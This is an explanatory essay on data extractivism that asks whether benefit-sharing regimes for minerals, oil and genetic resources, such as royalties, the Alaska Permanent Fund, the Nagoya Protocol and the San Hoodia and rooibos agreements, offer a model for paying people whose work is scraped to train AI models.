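# Data extractivism and AI training data: do benefit-sharing rules for natural resources apply to scraped human work?

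## What is data extractivism, and how is training data gathered?

Data extractivism is the claim that companies which take data from people to build commercial systems repeat an older pattern, the removal of natural resources from poorer regions for the profit of richer ones. Critics first applied the phrase to search engines and social media, and now apply it to generative AI, whose developers copy human writing, images and posts to train models. Governments responded to resource extraction with consent requirements, royalties and benefit-sharing, which requires those who profit from a resource to share part of the gain, in money or in kind, with those who provided it. Similar rules might suit scraping (the automated copying of web pages and files in bulk) if it is the same sort of taking. Judging whether it is requires knowing what extractivism is, which parts of it critics see in data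 collection, and what AI developers collect and from whom.

### Extractivism

The word "extractivism" comes from Latin America, where activists and scholars argued over *extractivismo* during the commodity boom of the 2000s. The strictest definition comes from the Uruguayan researcher Eduardo Gudynas, whose *Extractivismos* (2018) limits the term to the appropriation of natural resources in large volume or at high intensity, where at least half is exported as raw material with little or no industrial processing. He had a political reason for this precision, because some people in the debate called any use of nature extractivism, which puts a peasant growing food for the household in the same class as a soy monoculture on the Brazilian savanna. The export requirement separates the two. His definition covers fishing, forestry and farming as well as mining and oil, whether the owner is a foreign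 corporation, a state company or a miners' cooperative.

Gudynas's definition does not include environmental damage, so a project that wrecks a valley to supply the home market is not extractivism in his sense. Other definitions make damage central. Global South Studies' *Extractivism and Extractivismo*, an encyclopedia entry on how Latin American activists and intellectuals use the term, includes exploitation that prevents nature from renewing itself.

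In *Extractivism and neoextractivism*, the Ecuadorian economist Alberto Acosta argues that extractivism began on a massive scale some 500 years ago, when the conquest of the Americas, Africa and Asia set some regions to producing raw materials and others to manufacturing. Little of the value stays where the resources are extracted, he writes. Mines and oilfields hire few people and buy their machinery and specialist services abroad. Processing happens in the importing country, and some exporters of crude oil import petroleum products because they never built enough refineries. Transnational companies take most of the profit, and nearby communities live with the pollution. Acosta adds that whether a resource is renewable depends on how fast it is extracted, since a forest cut faster than it grows back runs out much as an ore deposit does.

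Gudynas uses a separate word, *extrahección*, for extractivism that violates the rights of people or of nature. It comes from a Latin verb that he translates as tearing out with violence. He argues that such projects depend on weakening people's rights, because governments would almost never approve them if companies informed communities properly and counted all the hidden costs.

This literature describes five elements of extractivism: large volume, export with little processing, no effective consent from the people affected, gains that arise elsewhere, and damage left behind. Gudynas's definition includes only volume (or intensity) and export with little processing. He and Acosta report finding the other three where extractivism operates. The writers who later applied the term to data relied mostly on two of these three, the lack of consent and where the gains go.

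### From minerals to data

Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, proposed the idea of "data extractivism" in *Digital Intermediation of Everything*, an essay for the Council of Europe from around 2017. He drew a direct parallel with what energy firms and commodity producers do. The premise is that "users are valuable stocks of data", and companies design clever ways to make people part with it. They want the data for advertising, where more of it brings higher earnings per user, and for deep learning, where millions of varied users help to train the system. Morozov also used the idea to explain why people feel distracted and tired on Facebook or Twitter, which commentators usually blamed on weak willpower. He argued that the companies built those sites to maximise clicks because clicks produce data.

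He described both political and economic consequences. Ambitious public projects in health or education come to depend on a technology company as an intermediary, as when Britain's National Health Service let Google apply its AI to the records of several million patients to look for early signs of kidney disease. Immense wealth also flows to a handful of investors, and the few firms that hold the data may become gatekeepers for everyone else, but he did not base either criticism on a claim that users deserve payment.

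Latin American writers drew the same parallel with more attention to geography. ALAI's *Framing the technological debate in economic justice (I)* describes data as a raw material that a few corporations extract from online transactions worldwide and concentrate in the United States. In its account, most governments, especially in the global South, either do not understand the implications or cannot prevent them.

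In *Extractivism at Your Fingertips*, Chagnon, Hagolani-Albov and Hokkanen report that Gudynas opposed applying the term "extractivism" beyond natural resources, to finance for example. He thought this weakened it as a descriptive tool and so hampered the search for alternatives. They still favor the wider use, arguing that the term should depend on the logic and mindset of extraction, whatever the resource. They consider the lack of meaningful agreement a hallmark of data extractivism. Terms of service are long and hard to read, they can contain clauses that strip users of rights over their data, and users who refuse them cannot use the product.

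The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias make the stronger claim that appropriating data from human life continues colonial appropriation. They call this data colonialism. In *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019), they concede that the modes, intensities, scales and contexts of dispossession have changed since the age of empires, but argue that the underlying drive is still to acquire "territory" and resources from which capital can extract value. The *Preface for The Costs of Connection*, their book of the same year, describes a systematic attempt to turn all human lives and relations into inputs for profit. Chagnon and colleagues relay that Couldry and Mejias also compare consenting by clicking "I agree" to the Spanish conquistadors' *Requerimiento*, with concentrated economic power in place of soldiers. The conquistadors read out this demand for submission in front of a notary,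 to people who could not understand it, and then treated the reading as legal cover for force.

Couldry and Mejias still mean the claim literally in their later work. In *Today's colonial data grab is deepening global inequalities* (2024), they describe "a new stage of colonialism's ongoing appropriation of the world's resources", and they told Anna D'Alton of the LSE Review of Books that the result is an emerging social order that benefits elites. In Truthout's *AI Companies Want to Colonize Our Data. Here's How We Stop Them* (2024), they compare AI companies' treatment of online content with the British claim that Australia was *terra nullius*, no one's land, although people had lived there for millennia. They also say that copyright lawsuits do not address most of what is happening, since companies can draw on emails, photos and videos that nobody thinks of as works. The publisher's description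 of Couldry's *Predatory AI* (2026) extends the argument from people's data to their thinking, and warns against trading away "our own cognitive resources" to corporations.

The most direct application to training data appeared in 2026, when Bot Populi, an online magazine of the organisation IT for Change, published an essay on "LLM extractivism" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots). It lists five harms:

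- appropriation, because cultural work enters datasets with no systematic consent, attribution or benefit-sharing;
- disembedding, because training strips a text or image of its social setting and treats it as statistical material;
- commodification, because the outputs compete with the people whose work made them possible;
- concentration of money and power in the firms that own the models;
- homogenisation of expression over time.

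Critics of data extractivism make two different accusations. The economic one is that companies earn money from material whose makers receive nothing. The political one is that a few companies dominate everyone else by deciding what to collect, how to use it and on what terms others may have the result. Payment could settle the economic complaint but not the political one, since a photographer who receives a royalty still has no say in what the model is used for. Couldry and Mejias are mainly concerned with domination. The Bot Populi essay makes both accusations and argues that fair compensation for creators would not be enough, because communities would still have no part in governing systems built on their knowledge.

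### How content reaches a model

Building a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, begins with a crawl of the web. A crawler is a program that starts from a list of web addresses, downloads each page and adds the links on it to the list. Site owners can use a small file, robots.txt, to ask crawlers to keep away from some or all of their pages, but a crawler can ignore the request.

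Developers can get some of their training data from existing web archives. Common Crawl, an American non-profit, has been copying large parts of the web for well over a decade and gives its archives away. A publisher who starts blocking crawlers therefore does not affect the copies an archive has already made.

Much of a raw crawl is useless for training, including menus, cookie notices, spam and copies of the same press release from hundreds of sites. Developers remove menus and notices, sort text by language, delete duplicates and discard pages that automatic classifiers score as low in quality. They also weight what is left, so that training may use an encyclopedia several times and a forum thread once. According to a Bot Populi essay, the training data for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, combined filtered parts of Common Crawl with books, Wikipedia and WebText, a collection of pages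 that Reddit users had linked to. The essay puts the web archives behind this data at tens of terabytes before filtering. A common source for image generators was LAION-5B, a dataset of more than 5 billion pairs of images and captions from the web. These examples are old because, as the essay notes, major AI firms now treat their training datasets as trade secrets, so outsiders know much less about what went into the models of 2026.

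During training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. Repeating this over a very large body of text produces a system that can write, translate and program. The parameters are not a collection of the original files, although models can reproduce some passages word for word, especially ones that recur often in the data. A single page usually changes the parameters very slightly, so its contribution is hard to determine.

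Further material arrives by other routes:

- **Users' chats and posts.** A company that runs a chatbot can train later versions on what people type into it, within terms and settings that differ from firm to firm. A company that owns a social network can do the same with posts and photos.
- **Licensed data.** Some owners sell access. The Truthout article mentions deals by the publisher Axel Springer and by Reddit.
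- **Commissioned data.** Developers pay people to write sample answers, label images and rate a model's replies. Couldry and Mejias point to the hidden share of this kind of work that people in the global South do.

Commissioned workers have an employer or client and earn a wage, however low. Their disputes are about pay and conditions, which labour law and contracts already address in some form. The harder cases involve people who supplied material without any such arrangement.

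### Who supplies it

*Professional creators* are novelists, journalists, translators, illustrators and others who make a living from their work. They or their publishers usually hold the copyright in it. Artists have sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt over models that can imitate their recognisable styles. These creators also compete with the models for work. According to Bot Populi, concept artists in games and entertainment have reported losing freelance commissions as clients try out image generators.

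Volunteers write Wikipedia, answer strangers' programming questions and maintain open-source code. Economists and lawyers call the result a knowledge commons, a shared stock of information that depends on its contributors. The complaint in the Bot Populi essay is that little of the money AI companies make from such repositories goes back into maintaining them. It would be odd to call the copying theft, because most contributors deliberately released their work under licences that allow reuse, sometimes on condition that the user credits the source.

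*Platform users* wrote the reviews, comments, captions and messages on commercial sites, generally without thinking of themselves as authors. They accepted terms of service, and the platform controls access to what they posted. Reddit, for example, sells licenses to an archive that its users wrote. Couldry and Mejias observed in 2024 that there were no high-profile court cases about ordinary people's emails, photos and videos.

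*Communities with shared heritage* include Indigenous peoples and speakers of small languages. Their songs, designs, stories or knowledge of plants may have no individual author, and the person who put a recording online may have had no authority to share it. These communities also face a dilemma that the other contributors mostly avoid. Over 90% of the world's languages are "low-resource", meaning that little digital text exists for them, so models serve their speakers badly. But developers who try to close this gap often scrape material without asking. Bot Populi calls this "extractive inclusion", meaning participation without decision-making power.

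One person can belong to all four groups. A Māori journalist might write for a newspaper, correct Wikipedia, post photos and know songs that belong to her tribe, and a single crawl could collect all of it. What she can fairly ask for may differ from item to item.

### Rival and excludable goods

Economists classify goods by two properties that separate minerals from most of this material. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, as with a sandwich. It is excludable if someone can withhold it from people who do not pay or have no permission, as a cinema does with people who have no ticket. Copper ore is rival, and whoever controls the mine can usually keep others out. A web article is non-rival because a crawler's copy leaves the original available to other readers. It is only partly excludable because the publisher can put it behind a paywall or login but has little practical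 control over copies already in other people's archives.

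## What do benefit-sharing rules for natural resources require?

The oldest benefit-sharing rules cover ore and oil, which stay in one place and take heavy equipment to remove. Governments later extended the idea to plants, seeds and the knowledge of how to use them. These are much harder to guard, and charging for them has raised far less money.

### Royalties and public funds

In most countries the state owns the minerals and oil underground, regardless of who owns the surface, and a company needs its permission to extract them. The state then tries to capture the resource rent, which is what a scarce resource earns above the full cost of extracting it. That cost includes a normal return on capital. If a barrel of oil sells for $70 and costs $45 to produce, including that return, the rent is $25. The company would have drilled for $45 a barrel, so in principle the state can take most of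 the $25 without deterring it.

A royalty takes a fixed share of the value of what a company extracts, whether or not it makes a profit. Officials can check it easily because they need only the volume and the price, but it can shut down a marginal field. A 12.5% royalty takes $8.75 from the $70 barrel. If the price falls to $48, it still takes $6, twice the remaining rent of $3. A tax on profits avoids this problem because it shrinks with the rent, but officials must audit costs that companies have an incentive to inflate.

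Norway relies mainly on taxing oil companies' profits, at a rate of 78%. It also owns stakes in many fields. The proceeds go into a fund worth roughly $2 trillion, which invests only abroad. A guideline limits government spending from the fund over time to its expected real return, currently 3% a year. That money goes into the national budget rather than directly to citizens.

Alaska does send cheques. Since 1976 its constitution has required at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties to go into the Alaska Permanent Fund, and the state may invest that capital but not spend it. Residents have received a yearly dividend from the earnings since 1982. The formula in state law adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21% of the total, and divides half of the result among eligible residents:

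dividend per person = (0.5 × 0.21 × five years' net income) ÷ number of eligible residents

Income of $20 billion over five years would therefore give 600,000 people $3,500 each. Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed a payment of about that size for 2024. According to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024), legislators refused because it would have left a deficit of about $1 billion. They could refuse because the Alaska Supreme Court had ruled in 2017 that the formula did not bind them. The eventual payment was $1,702, including an energy rebate.

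The amount has fallen since. In 2025, more than 600,000 people qualified for $1,000 each (Alaska Department of Revenue, *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount*, 2025), one of the lowest payouts in 20 years (Fortune, 2025). The 2026 dividend is $1,200, including $200 for energy relief (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026). Politics explains some of the change. Since 2020, lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years (Brooks, *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025), and 2026 was one.

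The fund itself has lasted. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026) puts payments to current generations at $51.4 billion since the fund began, with $63.1 billion kept for future generations. But the constitution protects only the capital. The residents' share depends on a yearly vote and competes with schools and health care for money. Brooks reports that the fund now pays for 50–60% of state operations in an ordinary year.

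Neither country's fund gives extra money to people who live beside the wells. Mining companies sometimes pay nearby communities by contract, especially in Canada and Australia, where they sign agreements with Indigenous communities that cover jobs, training, payments and environmental monitoring. How much a community gets depends heavily on what it owns. At the Red Dog zinc mine in north-west Alaska, the ore belongs to NANA, a corporation whose shareholders are Iñupiat. NANA's share of the mine's net proceeds reached 25% in 2007 and rises by five percentage points every five years, up to half. Few communities own the minerals beneath them, and the rest must rely on whatever right they have to be asked before mining begins.

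### Free, prior and informed consent

Consent is free if nobody pressures the community, prior if the community decides before the government approves the project, and informed if it knows what the project will involve. Two international texts apply this principle to Indigenous peoples' land, and lawyers still argue over whether either gives a community the power to stop a mine.

Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization, adopted in 1989, binds only the two dozen or so countries that have ratified it. Where the state owns the minerals, it must consult the indigenous and tribal peoples concerned before it permits exploration or mining. It must aim for their agreement or consent, but it may go ahead without either. These peoples should share in the benefits "wherever possible" and receive fair compensation for damage.

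The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted by the General Assembly in 2007, has stronger wording but is not itself binding. It calls on states to consult "in order to obtain" free and informed consent before they approve any project that affects a people's land or resources, and it specifically mentions mineral extraction. It goes further by prohibiting the relocation of a people, or the storage of hazardous materials on its land, without consent.

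Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against the Declaration, partly because they feared it would give Indigenous peoples a veto, though all four later endorsed it. Governments with large mining industries tend to read "in order to obtain" consent as a duty to seek it in good faith. Many Indigenous organisations reply that if a government may proceed whatever the answer, it has only consulted. In 2009 James Anaya, then the UN special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, argued that the Declaration gives no general veto, but that a significant, direct impact on a people's life or territory creates a strong presumption against proceeding without consent. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had made a similar distinction in 2007, in a case about logging and mining concessions on Saramaka land in Suriname. It required consent for large projects with a major impact, and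 consultation, an impact assessment and a reasonable share of the benefits for smaller ones.

International law therefore gives communities something close to a veto over the most destructive projects, but far less power over others. National law can be stricter. The Philippines, for example, requires proof of the community's consent before the government grants mining rights on ancestral land.

### Contracts for genetic resources

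Until the 1990s, plants and seeds had no comparable protection. *Access and Benefit-Sharing in the Age of Digital Biology* (Phillips, Smyth and de Beer) recounts that the 1983 International Undertaking on Plant Genetic Resources treated them as a common heritage that should be available without restriction. A company could collect a plant for free and then patent what it made from it. *Access and Benefit Sharing and Digital Sequence Information* (Frison and Tsioumani, 2022) describes the rules that followed as a reaction to this privatisation and to developing countries' complaints that it was unjust.

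The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) of 1992 replaced common heritage with national control by recognising each state's sovereign rights over the genetic resources in its territory. Sharing the benefits from their use is one of the convention's three aims, alongside conservation and sustainable use. The convention has 196 parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026), but the United States is not one of them. The Nagoya Protocol, adopted in 2010 and in effect since 2014, set out a procedure for sharing benefits. This system, called access and benefit-sharing (ABS), ties permission to use genetic resources to a share of the benefits.

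A German company that wants to study a Malaysian plant would first apply to the Malaysian authorities for prior informed consent. If an Indigenous community holds the plant or knows how to use it, the company also needs the community's agreement. The company then signs a contract on mutually agreed terms, which sets out what it may do and what it owes. One Ethiopian agreement, for example, set an upfront payment of $50,000, a yearly licence fee of $2,000 and a royalty of 3.5% on net profits. Malaysia then issues a permit and publishes it in an international online register, where it serves as a certificate that the company obtained the plant lawfully. In Germany, a checkpoint (an authority that monitors users) asks the company to declare, with evidence, that it did so. The European Union collects these declarations from researchers working on the material, and again at the final stage of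 product development.

The provider can refuse consent. Malaysian law lists the grounds for refusal, which include national interest, food security and environmental harm. A country can also choose not to require consent, and 21 governments told the CBD's secretariat that they do not require it for access to their genetic resources.

### The San and Hoodia

The best-known test of these principles began before the Protocol existed. The San of southern Africa have long eaten Hoodia, a succulent, to stave off hunger and thirst. Colonial botanists published that knowledge, and in 1963 South Africa's state research council, the CSIR, included the plant in a project on edible wild species. According to the CBD's *The Commercial Development of Hoodia*, the CSIR patented the use of the plant's appetite-suppressing compounds in the mid-1990s without asking the San. In 1998 it licensed the patent to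 a British company, Phytopharm, which brought in the drug maker Pfizer. A newspaper reported that the CSIR had told Phytopharm that the San, who numbered about 100,000, "no longer existed". Its permits to collect the plant gave the CSIR consent to use the material, but it had no consent to use the knowledge that made the plant interesting.

In 2001 two campaigning organisations, Biowatch and Action Aid, alerted the foreign press, and the publicity pushed the CSIR into negotiations. The San could have challenged the patent. Many found the idea of owning life abhorrent, and their lawyers could have argued that the invention was not new because others had already published the knowledge. But the San were poor and chose a share of the income. In a February 2002 memorandum, the CSIR recognised the San as the custodians of the knowledge, and the San gave up any claim to co-own the patents. The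 two sides also agreed to treat each other as the primary parties, which effectively excluded the Nama, Damara and Topnaar, who had very probably used the plant too.

The final agreement followed in March 2003. The San would receive 8% of the milestone payments and 6% of the royalties that the CSIR got from its licensee, according to *Leveraging Economic Growth through Benefit Sharing*, published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The CSIR's own income would be a small part of sales. If the CSIR's royalty had been a hypothetical 3% of sales, the San would have received $1.80 for every $1,000 of product sold.

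SouthAfrica.info's *Indigenous plant benefits San* reported that milestone payments were expected to total 8 to 12 million rand over four years, and that the first instalment was 259,000 rand. Pfizer withdrew in 2003. Unilever took over, ran safety trials and planted some 300 hectares before also withdrawing. Milestone payments did reach a San trust, but no licensee ever sold a product (Schroeder, Chennells and colleagues, 2019, *The Rooibos Benefit Sharing Agreement*). The money may also have been shared unevenly. *Model and experiences of initiating collaboration with traditional healers*, about HIV research in Namibia, mentions a belief that the San there had not benefited.

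Meanwhile, other people were selling Hoodia. The agreement bound only the organisation that had signed it, and the patent covered an extract, so anyone could grind up the plant and put it in a diet pill. By 2006 traders were moving more than 600 tonnes of fresh plant a year, much of it illegally, and North American sellers mentioned the San in their advertising. The CBD case study found that the San received nothing from this trade and that many of the products contained little or no Hoodia.

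### What the Nagoya Protocol has produced

The first full set of national reports under the Protocol, which governments filed in 2026, suggests that small payments are normal. The Hoodia case alone could not show this, because most candidate drugs fail. The CBD Secretariat's *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026) found that 23 countries had received about $53 million in total since the Protocol took effect. India, Costa Rica and South Africa received more than four-fifths of it, and ten of the others received less than $100,000 each. The total is an estimate because countries used different currencies, periods and definitions.

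Van Vooren and Gevrenova (2026), lawyers who advise companies on these rules, reviewed 103 national reports and found almost the same total, $54 million, or about $6 million a year worldwide. They also report that a large company can spend several hundred thousand to several million dollars a year on compliance, and that a few spend more than $10 million. If so, some companies pay more for lawyers and tracking systems than all the provider countries combined receive. The compliance figures come from their own practice, and Van Vooren represents industry on the steering committee of a UN biodiversity fund, so these figures deserve more caution than the income figures, which the secretariat's analysis supports.

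The reports also give some idea of how far governments can track what they release. The table uses the CBD Secretariat's figures for March 2026.

| Stage | Countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Permits issued | 64 | about 24,000 |
| Certificates published in the international register | 34 | 6,269 |
| Checkpoint notices published | 15 | 371 |

The permit count is too high for a strict comparison because it includes export permits and other documents unrelated to benefit-sharing. Certificates have also multiplied since 2018, when there were 146. But checkpoint notices are the published record of what happens to material after it leaves the provider, and there is one for every 17 certificates.

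Payment totals are an incomplete measure of benefits. Drug and cosmetics research takes years to produce a sale, and South Africa's total leaves out what companies pay directly to harvesters. 59 countries also reported non-monetary benefits, mostly shared research results, joint publications and training. In Ethiopia, a project on East African sandalwood created more than 130 permanent jobs and gave a village a pumped water supply. Even so, Indigenous representatives expressed concern in August 2026 that progress under the Protocol was only moderate (*Statement on behalf of the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity*, 2026).

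It is harder to know how much research the rules have prevented, because a count of permits leaves out scientists who gave up before applying. Frison and Tsioumani write only that unclear rules have "arguably caused difficulties for academic research". There is reason to worry, since most permits are for non-commercial work and much of the paperwork therefore falls on people who will have no revenue to share. Peru also told the secretariat that users thought its rate for traditional knowledge, 15% of net sales, was too high, and that this may have delayed agreements. By the time Phillips and colleagues wrote, Peru had granted more than 80 authorisations for access to genetic resources and had received mostly shared results and help with building up its own research.

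### A common pool for seeds

Separate contracts suit crops especially badly. A modern wheat variety can have dozens of ancestors from as many countries, and no breeder could negotiate with all of them or work out what each contributed. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture (the Plant Treaty) deals with this through a shared seed system. Governments adopted the treaty in 2001 under the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), and it now has 155 parties. The parties contribute seeds of 35 groups of food crops and 29 forage species, and anyone who takes seed from the system accepts the same standard contract. Payments go to a common fund for farmers in developing countries, whichever country the seed came from.

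The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–29 November 2025* (2025) describes two ways to pay under the contract. A company can pay 0.77% of gross sales of any new product that contains material from the pool, if it restricts others from using that product for research and breeding. Or it can pay 0.5% of gross sales of all its products of that crop, whether or not they contain pooled material, so no one has to trace the products' ancestry.

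Hardly any users of the system have paid into the fund. FAO's *The Benefit-sharing Fund* (2025) lists $36.9 million in contributions up to May 2025, of which $824,680, a little over 2%, came from users. Nunhems, a Dutch seed company, supplied almost nine-tenths of the user payments. Governments, led by Norway and Italy, voluntarily gave most of the other money, so in practice the fund runs on foreign aid. It has still supported 108 projects in 78 countries, including seed banks and farmer training.

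The contract's terms explain part of the shortfall. Under the 0.77% option, a company owes nothing if it leaves its new variety open to other breeders, and the usual form of plant variety protection leaves it open. Breeding also takes so long that a payment may fall due a decade or more after the company received the seed.

Governments have known about the problem since at least 2013, when they set up a working group, which met 14 times, to raise more money from users. At the latest session of the treaty's governing body, in Lima in November 2025, they again failed to agree. Most developing countries wanted every user to pay a subscription, while many rich countries wanted to keep the option of paying for single samples. They also disagreed over whether the contract should cover genetic data and over adding more crops, which many developing countries saw as a threat to their sovereignty.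 On the last evening the chair offered a compromise that left the payment rates blank until the next session. India, speaking for Asia's developing countries, objected that delegates had received the text in English only, with little time to read it. Delegates noted the proposal in the meeting's report, left the old contract in force, and also failed to agree on a fundraising target.

### What the rules presuppose

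All of these systems need a provider whom the user can identify. That is simple for an oilfield with one legal owner. When several peoples share knowledge, someone has to decide which of them are providers, as happened in the Hoodia memorandum at the expense of the Nama and Damara. Sometimes nobody can identify the provider. When a company in Bhutan developed a supplement from shilajit, a resin that seeps from mountain rocks, it signed an agreement with the government alone, because officials could not establish which community the knowledge came from.

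The provider also needs to control access to the resource. A state can fence a mine and a seed bank can require a signed agreement, but the San could not control access to their knowledge once botanists had published it. Bad publicity pushed the CSIR to negotiate because, unlike the sellers of diet pills, it was a public research council with a reputation to lose.

Royalties also depend on someone being able to trace the resource from its source to the product. Biological material is very hard to trace because one seed can yield a whole crop and breeders mix lines from many places. Costa Rica exempts some old collections from its consent rule because their origin is uncertain. Phillips and colleagues argue that genomics is further weakening the link between source and product, as researchers need less and less of the original organism and can share a digital sequence without a sample. The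 Plant Treaty's 0.5% option removes the need to trace each ingredient, but someone must still know which companies took seed from the pool.

Finally, the user has to be subject to a law that someone enforces. A mining company that breaks the rules can lose its mine, but a laboratory abroad answers to its own government, and fewer than half of the Protocol's parties have set up even one checkpoint. American regulators acted against Hoodia sellers only for false weight-loss claims and doubtful safety. The United States has never joined the Convention, so its officials had no duty under it to collect anything for the San.

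The case of rooibos, a South African tea plant, suggests that a strong hold over users can make up for a lack of control over access. Knowledge of the plant had been public for about 150 years when the San began to press their claim in 2010, and the industry asked why it should pay for something so old. Schroeder and colleagues, who include the San's lawyer and allies of the San and Khoi negotiators, describe what followed. South African law covered any commercial use of a native plant that drew on traditional knowledge, so the industry had to negotiate. The San and the Khoi agreed early on to split the proceeds equally, which settled who the provider was. After nine years, the parties signed an agreement under which processors pay 1.5% of the price they give farmers for the raw leaf. Rooibos grows commercially in only one region, and the crop passes through the processors before it reaches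 the market, so the government can collect the money from them without knowing who first learned what from whom.

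## If copying leaves the original in place, why would payment be owed?

The San and Khoi could still use everything they knew about rooibos after other people began selling the tea, so the 1.5% that processors now pay does not replace anything they had used up. A writer likewise still has her article after a developer scrapes it, so it is not obvious what a payment would be for. This is the strongest objection to treating scraping like mining.

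One possible answer is that payment is useful because writers would otherwise produce less. Another is that developers owe it even if it changes nobody's behaviour. Economists can say a good deal about when payment is useful, but whether developers owe it is a harder, moral question.

### What a royalty pays for

In 1931 the economist Harold Hotelling worked out what the owner of an exhaustible resource gives up by selling it. If a mine owner sells a tonne of ore today, she cannot sell it next year. Suppose she expects to earn $105 above the cost of extraction by selling it next year, and the interest rate is 5%. She should refuse anything less than $100 above that cost today, because $100 in the bank would grow to $105 in a year. Economists call that $100 the user cost, which is today's value of the future sale she gives up.

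lowest acceptable price today = cost of extraction + user cost

A royalty partly pays a resource's owner for losing the chance to sell what is extracted. The rest of the resource rent has other sources, such as an unusually rich deposit that is cheap to mine.

For text, the user cost is normally zero, because a newspaper that lets one developer copy its archive today can sell the same archive to another tomorrow. An exclusive licence is an exception, since the newspaper gives up its other sales, and *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) reports that exclusivity raises the price. The paper also reports that some uses spoil data for later users. For example, if exam questions leak into a model's training data, a good score no longer shows that the model can work out the answers. A model may also take a writer's customers, but that loss depends on how people use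 the model, not on the copying itself.

When the user cost is zero, charging for each use can exclude people who would have benefited without making anyone worse off, but charging nothing can be worse. Suppose a text costs 10 to write and three developers would each gain 8 from training on it. Their combined gain of 24 exceeds the cost, so the text is worth writing, and all three should use it. At a price of zero, a writer with no other income from the text would not write it, and no developer would pay the full 10 alone for a gain of 8. If each developer pays 4, the writer receives 12, which is 2 more than the text cost to write, and each developer is 4 better off.

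If a university laboratory would gain 3 from the same text, it would not pay a price of 4, and society would lose that 3 even though letting the laboratory use the text would cost nothing. The writer could offer it a discount, but she would have to stop the developers from claiming the discount too. Alternatively, a government could pay her the 10 and let everyone use the text for free, but officials would then have to decide which texts are worth 10.

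This example is a weaker argument for payment than it seems, because it concerns a text that has not been written yet. Once the text is online, the writer has already spent the 10, and a charge only transfers money and keeps some users out. Governments cannot ignore old texts altogether, since writers who see that nobody pays for them may write fewer new ones. But many people write for other reasons. A cyclist may post repair advice for pleasure, and a newspaper's subscribers may already cover its costs. On these grounds, developers should pay only the difference between what new work costs and what its other readers and funders provide. That amount may depend little on how much a developer copies, whereas a royalty on ore rises with every tonne.

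Collecting the money can also cost more than it brings in. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) warns of a "tragedy of the anticommons", in which a resource goes to waste because too many owners can veto its use. He estimates that letting developers mine works unless the rightsholder objects would preserve €942 billion of additional GDP in the European Union by 2035, compared with requiring permission first. The estimate assumes that requiring permission substantially slows AI development, and it depends heavily on the size of that slowdown. It also leaves out how developers and writers would divide the gains. The veto problem is real, but a payment set by law would avoid it because developers would not need each owner's permission.

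### Jones and Tonetti on who should own data

One economic case for giving people ownership of their data does not depend on depletion. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti 2019, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020) argues that data would be used more widely if consumers owned it.

In their model, many firms each make their own version of a product, such as a self-driving car. Every purchase generates a piece of data, and a firm's output depends on its data and its labour:

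output = data^η × labour

The exponent η (eta) measures how important data is, and its baseline value is 0.06. Doubling labour alone doubles output, while doubling both labour and data multiplies it by 2^1.06, or about 2.08. A firm can learn from its own customers' data and from data it buys from other firms. Since data is non-rival, a recording from one Tesla could train every carmaker's software without making Tesla's any worse. However, consumers dislike the loss of privacy that comes with sharing.

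If firms own the data, they use all the data their customers generate, because they don't bear the loss of privacy themselves. They sell little of it to other firms, because a rival with Tesla's data, for example, is more likely to put Tesla out of business. If that happened, Tesla's shareholders would lose heavily, but society would lose much less, since another firm would take over the product and the knowledge of how to make it would survive. So each firm stops selling data when the profit from selling more no longer covers the added risk of failure, and it sells far less than would be best for society.

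Consumers have no such reason to hold back. A driver who owns her data can sell it to Tesla, Waymo and anyone else, and she weighs the income against her privacy. The best share of data for other firms to use is

best share = √[(1/κ) × η/(1 − η)]

where κ (kappa) measures how much people mind losing privacy. With κ at 0.20 and η at 0.06, this comes to 56%. Consumers sell slightly less because firms have some monopoly power, which keeps the price of data too low. In the baseline example this multiplies the share by √0.75, which brings it down to 49%.

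| Who decides | Share of data other firms use | Welfare compared with the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A planner seeking the best outcome | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers, who own the data | 49% | 99.5% |
| Firms, which own the data | 13% | 92.5% |
| A government that bans data sales | 0% | 39.6% |

Welfare here covers both consumption and privacy. The ban does so badly because each firm can then learn only from its own customers, however large the economy grows. Jones and Tonetti present these numbers as an illustration, and they base η on a "casual guess" that data accounts for no more than 5% of GDP. The ranking of the two kinds of ownership is more robust. When they varied the importance of data, the value of privacy and the threat from rivals, consumer ownership was never more than 0.7% worse than firm ownership, and on average it was 3% to 8% better.

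The result assumes that consumers cannot promise to sell to only one firm. If Tesla could pay drivers to refuse Waymo, it would, and the hoarding would return. The model therefore supports consumer ownership combined with a legal ban on exclusive deals or some other way to prevent them. It also assumes a middleman who collects everyone's data and resells it at no cost, which removes the transaction costs that worry Biga.

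The CGO's *Is data nonrivalrous*, a commentary on the paper, notes that the paper's conclusions depend on how the economists define data and rivalry. The definition of data matters a great deal for AI training because, in the model, data is a by-product of driving or shopping, so nobody has to pay people to create it, whereas a novel can take years to write. Public web pages also have the opposite problem from hoarding, because any developer can already crawl them. Giving writers a right to charge would probably reduce how much the pages are used.

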